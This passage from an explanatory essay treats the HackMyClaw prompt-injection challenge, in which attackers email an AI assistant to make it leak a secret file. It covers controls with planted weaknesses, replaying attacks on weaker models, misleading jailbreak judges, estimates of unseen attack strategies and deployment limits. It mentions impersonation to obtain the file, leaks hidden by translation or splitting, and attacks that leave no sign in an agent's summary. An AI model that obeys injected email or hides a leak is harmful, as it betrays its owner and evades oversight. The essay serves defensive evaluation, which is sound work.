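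Defences that include a detector need two controls. In the first, the attacker has to fool the labelling program without setting off the detector. In the second, the attacker has to set off the detector on purpose, because an attack that ignores the detector might pass the first control by luck. One published attack scored 26% on the first control and 63% on the second. A new attack that took account of the detector scored 99% and cut the defence's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

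Passing a positive control does not prove that an attack is adequate. Two of the 13 faulty evaluations passed. In one, the attack worked properly but the developers had aimed it at the wrong label, which the control could not reveal. In the other, the planted weakness was so easy to find that random alterations succeeded more than three quarters of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the hardest version of the control, making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds, and then checking that random alterations do much worse. Four of the improved attacks failed the control but still broke the real defences, so failing it does not make an attack useless.

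An organiser could do something similar with Fiu by secretly giving one copy an exception to its rules, such as permission to send the file to anyone who plausibly claims to be repairing the server. People who try impersonation should find it. The exception would be too broad if ordinary greetings also obtained the file, and too narrow if it required a password nobody could guess. This control is less rigorous than the one for pictures, because finding an exception in a prompt may take different skills from finding a weakness in the model's training.

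Controls can change how informative a null result is. If a crowd would rarely break even a vulnerable assistant, its failure hardly changes anyone's beliefs. But if similar crowds had broken eight of ten copies with planted weaknesses, a crowd would miss a weakness of that difficulty about 20% of the time. Its failure would then lower the probability that the assistant is vulnerable from, say, 90% to 64%. The real weakness may be harder to find than the planted ones.

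### Replaying the failed emails

Sending the same emails to weaker models is cheaper than recruiting another crowd. Irarrázaval wanted to test weaker models, and he still could if he kept the emails. Running all 6,000 once through a model with the same running costs would cost about another $500, and small models usually cost less.

If the emails also fail against a model that known attacks break easily, they were weak, and their failure against Fiu is unsurprising. The organiser should first have the owner ask the weaker assistant for the file, because a model that can't open a file or send an email would look secure.

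Emails that break that model may still have been far too weak to break Fiu's. In the Arena's transfer experiment, none of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5. It is therefore better to replay the emails on several models of increasing resistance and report the most resistant one they broke.

Each email should go to each model more than once. Dziemian and colleagues found that successful attacks did not always work again, even on the same model. An attack that works half the time has a 50% chance of failing on a single replay, but only about a 3% chance of failing on five replays in a row.

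A replay could also help show which part of the defence stopped the attacks. In June, Irarrázaval repeated that simple instructions work with a powerful model, and he had seen Fiu refer back to them in its written reasoning. This shows that the model used the security prompt, but not that it would have leaked the file without the prompt. Sending the same emails to a copy without the prompt would test that. If they all failed again, the emails would provide no evidence that the prompt helped.

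A serious limitation of replays is that the attackers wrote their emails for Fiu and can't revise them after seeing how a weaker model reacts. A replay therefore measures how well those emails work on the new target, not what the attackers could have achieved against it.

### Confirming that a success is real

Once a control or a challenge produces successes, the organiser needs a reliable way to recognise them. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes a testing program that reported many successful jailbreaks. Most were refusals that the program had misclassified as compliance because they quoted the harmful phrase.

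The paper explains this with Bayes's theorem. Let π be the share of attempts that really succeed, η the chance that the judge recognises a real success, and φ the chance that it flags a failure by mistake. The share of reported successes that are real is

πη / (πη + (1 − π)φ).

According to *Agentic Security*, judges that look for typical opening words flag roughly 90% of successful attempts (η ≈ 0.9) and roughly 30% of failed ones (φ ≈ 0.3) against modern models. If 10 of 1,000 attempts succeed, such a judge would flag nine of them and 297 failures, so only about 3% of its reported successes would be real.

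A secret makes it easier to judge whether an attack succeeded. If the file contains a long random string, a program can search all outgoing mail for it and will practically never raise a false alarm. It could still miss a leak that the assistant has translated into another alphabet or split between two emails. Missed leaks weaken a null result. If the search detects only a share η of leaks and finds none, the upper bound on the success rate rises from about 3/n to 3/(ηn). With 6,000 independent emails and a search that detects half of all leaks, the bound is 0.10% instead of 0.05%.

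### Estimating the strategies nobody has used yet

When some attacks succeed, the organiser will want to know whether those attacks have exposed most of the ways to break the system or only a few. Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch insects in a forest and want to estimate how many species they have missed. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied the ecologists' methods to fuzzing, in which a program tests software with huge numbers of generated inputs.

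Suppose a challenge produces 40 successes, and 10 of them used a strategy that appears only once. Take any success out of the record and ask whether its strategy appears among the other 39. For 10 of the 40 it does not, so a quarter of the successes would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The Good-Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking the Enigma cipher, uses this share to predict the next success. If f₁ is the number of strategies seen exactly once and n the number of successes, the chance that the next success uses a new strategy is about

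f₁ / n = 10 / 40 = 25%.

With so few successes, the estimate is rough. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) calculates that the average squared error can be as high as about 0.61/n. With n = 40 successes, the typical error is then 12 percentage points, so the true chance could easily be 15% or 35%.

A related estimator, Chao1, gives a lower bound on the total number of strategies. Suppose the 40 successes used 18 strategies, of which 10 appeared once and 5 twice. If S is the number of strategies seen and f₂ the number seen twice, the bound is approximately

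S + f₁² / (2f₂) = 18 + 100 / 10 = 28.

At least ten strategies would then remain unseen. By another formula that Böhme borrows from ecology, 40 more successes would be expected to reveal about six of them. The chance that the next success uses a new strategy would then be about 9%. Ecologists advise against extrapolating much beyond twice the original sample.

All these figures depend on what counts as one strategy. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the Arena's attempts into 27 broad strategies. With thousands of successes in so few classes, hardly any strategy would appear only once, so the estimated chance of a new one would be close to zero. The estimate would be close to 100% if every distinct text counted as a strategy, because nearly all would appear only once. The organiser should therefore decide on the classification before looking at the results, and count near-copies by the same person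 only once.

The method fails without successes because f₁ and n are then both zero, which leaves f₁/n undefined. For software, Böhme avoids this by classifying every input, whether or not it exposes an error, by what the program does with it, such as which path it takes through the code. If no input has exposed an error, he argues, any error must belong to a kind of behaviour not yet seen, so f₁/n is an upper bound on the chance that the next input exposes one. This requires software that always treats the same input the same way. A language model may refuse an email once and obey it the next time, so a leak could come from a strategy that has already failed a hundred times. The estimator would therefore measure how varied HackMyClaw's failed emails were but would put no limit on Fiu's chance of leaking.

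The Good-Turing estimate also fails if the attackers change. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on discovering knowledge with AI, limits the estimate to further samples from the same source. Böhme shows what can go wrong otherwise, using a fuzzer that learns from its earlier inputs. After ten minutes, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of a program's statements. The forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%, but actual coverage reached 83.3% after a sudden run of discoveries.

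Most of his other forecasts were accurate, and in tests on six programs the estimates improved as the fuzzer ran longer. He attributes this to the fuzzer changing less over time. There is no reason to expect the same of a crowd of attackers, since a new participant or tool can appear at any point. In the Arena, successes against two models rose sharply after participants found templates that worked widely.

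### A model report for HackMyClaw

A success rate means little unless the organiser describes what they measured. Chouldechova and colleagues ask for exact criteria for success, the range of goals the attackers might have, and the conditions they work under, including their resources and information. An organiser should also explain how they calculated the published rate from individual attempts.

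The description of HackMyClaw could be brief. The target was one OpenClaw assistant running Claude Opus 4.6 with a security prompt of about fifteen lines. Participants' only goal was to obtain the contents of one file by email. Fiu normally sent no replies. Irarrázaval restarted it several times, lost three days when Google suspended its account, and switched from batches to fresh contexts on an unstated date. The results for the four kinds of attacker could then follow in one line each.

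| Attacker | Evidence up to June 2026 | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | About 6,000 emails from about 2,000 people and no leak, but nobody has removed greetings, copies or unread mail from the count | 0.05% per email if all 6,000 were independent tests, 0.6% if only the first 500 count |
| Determined | No record of anyone's skill or hours, and a prize of at most $1,000 | Not tested |
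| Adaptive | Public prompt, but no replies and no record of who rehearsed on a copy | Not tested |
| Automated | Automated mass-sending banned | Not tested |

The organiser should write "not tested" on the line for determined attackers rather than leave the line out, because readers would otherwise tend to apply the 0.05% to everyone. Some determined attackers probably did take part, and the label may seem unfair to people who worked hard on their emails, but nobody can calculate a bound for determined attackers without knowing how many there were.

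A better challenge would fill in the other lines, but the numbers might not be reassuring. If five paid experts all found a planted weakness and then failed against the real assistant, the upper bound on the success rate for experts like them would still be 45%. Getting it below 10% would take 29 experts, who would cost a total of $116,000 at 40 hours each. For most owners of an email assistant, limiting what a successful attack can do would be far cheaper.

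### Deciding what to deploy

An owner should start from the line for the attackers the assistant is likely to face. Suppose it receives 1,000 casual attacks a year. At the most favourable bound of 0.05%, it would leak at most once every two years on average. If a leak costs $200, the expected loss is no more than $100 a year, and the owner can reasonably go ahead. If a leak costs $400,000, the expected loss could be as high as $200,000 a year, so the same bound is not reassuring.

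Where the table has "not tested", the owner should assume that an attack may succeed and work out what damage it would do. Irarrázaval seems to agree, since he wrote in June that he was considerably more optimistic than before but still wouldn't trust an agent with arbitrary permissions. Willison's advice against deployments where an injection could do irreversible damage follows from the same reasoning, because an owner can recover from a mislabelled email but not from a published secret.

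Several limits are easy to apply to an assistant like Fiu. An assistant that only sorts mail needs no access to a file of keys. If it needs a key, the key can be restricted to one service and expire after a day. Fiu's rule about asking its owner before sending mail was "just a prompt instruction, not a technical limit". If the mail program had enforced the rule, an attacker who completely fooled Fiu would still have needed the owner to approve the email.

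The owner's approval is a useful safeguard only if the owner can see what the assistant is about to do. In most of the Arena's scenarios, a successful attack left no sign in the agent's final message, and Dziemian and colleagues note that the full record of an agent's actions is usually too long for people to check effectively. The approval screen should therefore show the actual recipient, text and attachments instead of the assistant's summary. Dziemian and colleagues also recommend designs that keep untrusted text from controlling what the agent does next.

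These limits make the assistant less useful, and an owner who has to approve fifty emails a day may soon stop reading them. But their effect is much easier to verify than a lower attack success rate. Reducing the possible damage from $400,000 to $4,000 lowers the expected loss by as much as making attacks a hundred times less likely to succeed. To show that attacks succeed that much less often, a tester would need about a hundred times as many emails without a successful attack, 600,000 instead of 6,000. The owner can confirm the smaller damage by checking which files, accounts and payments the assistant can reach.
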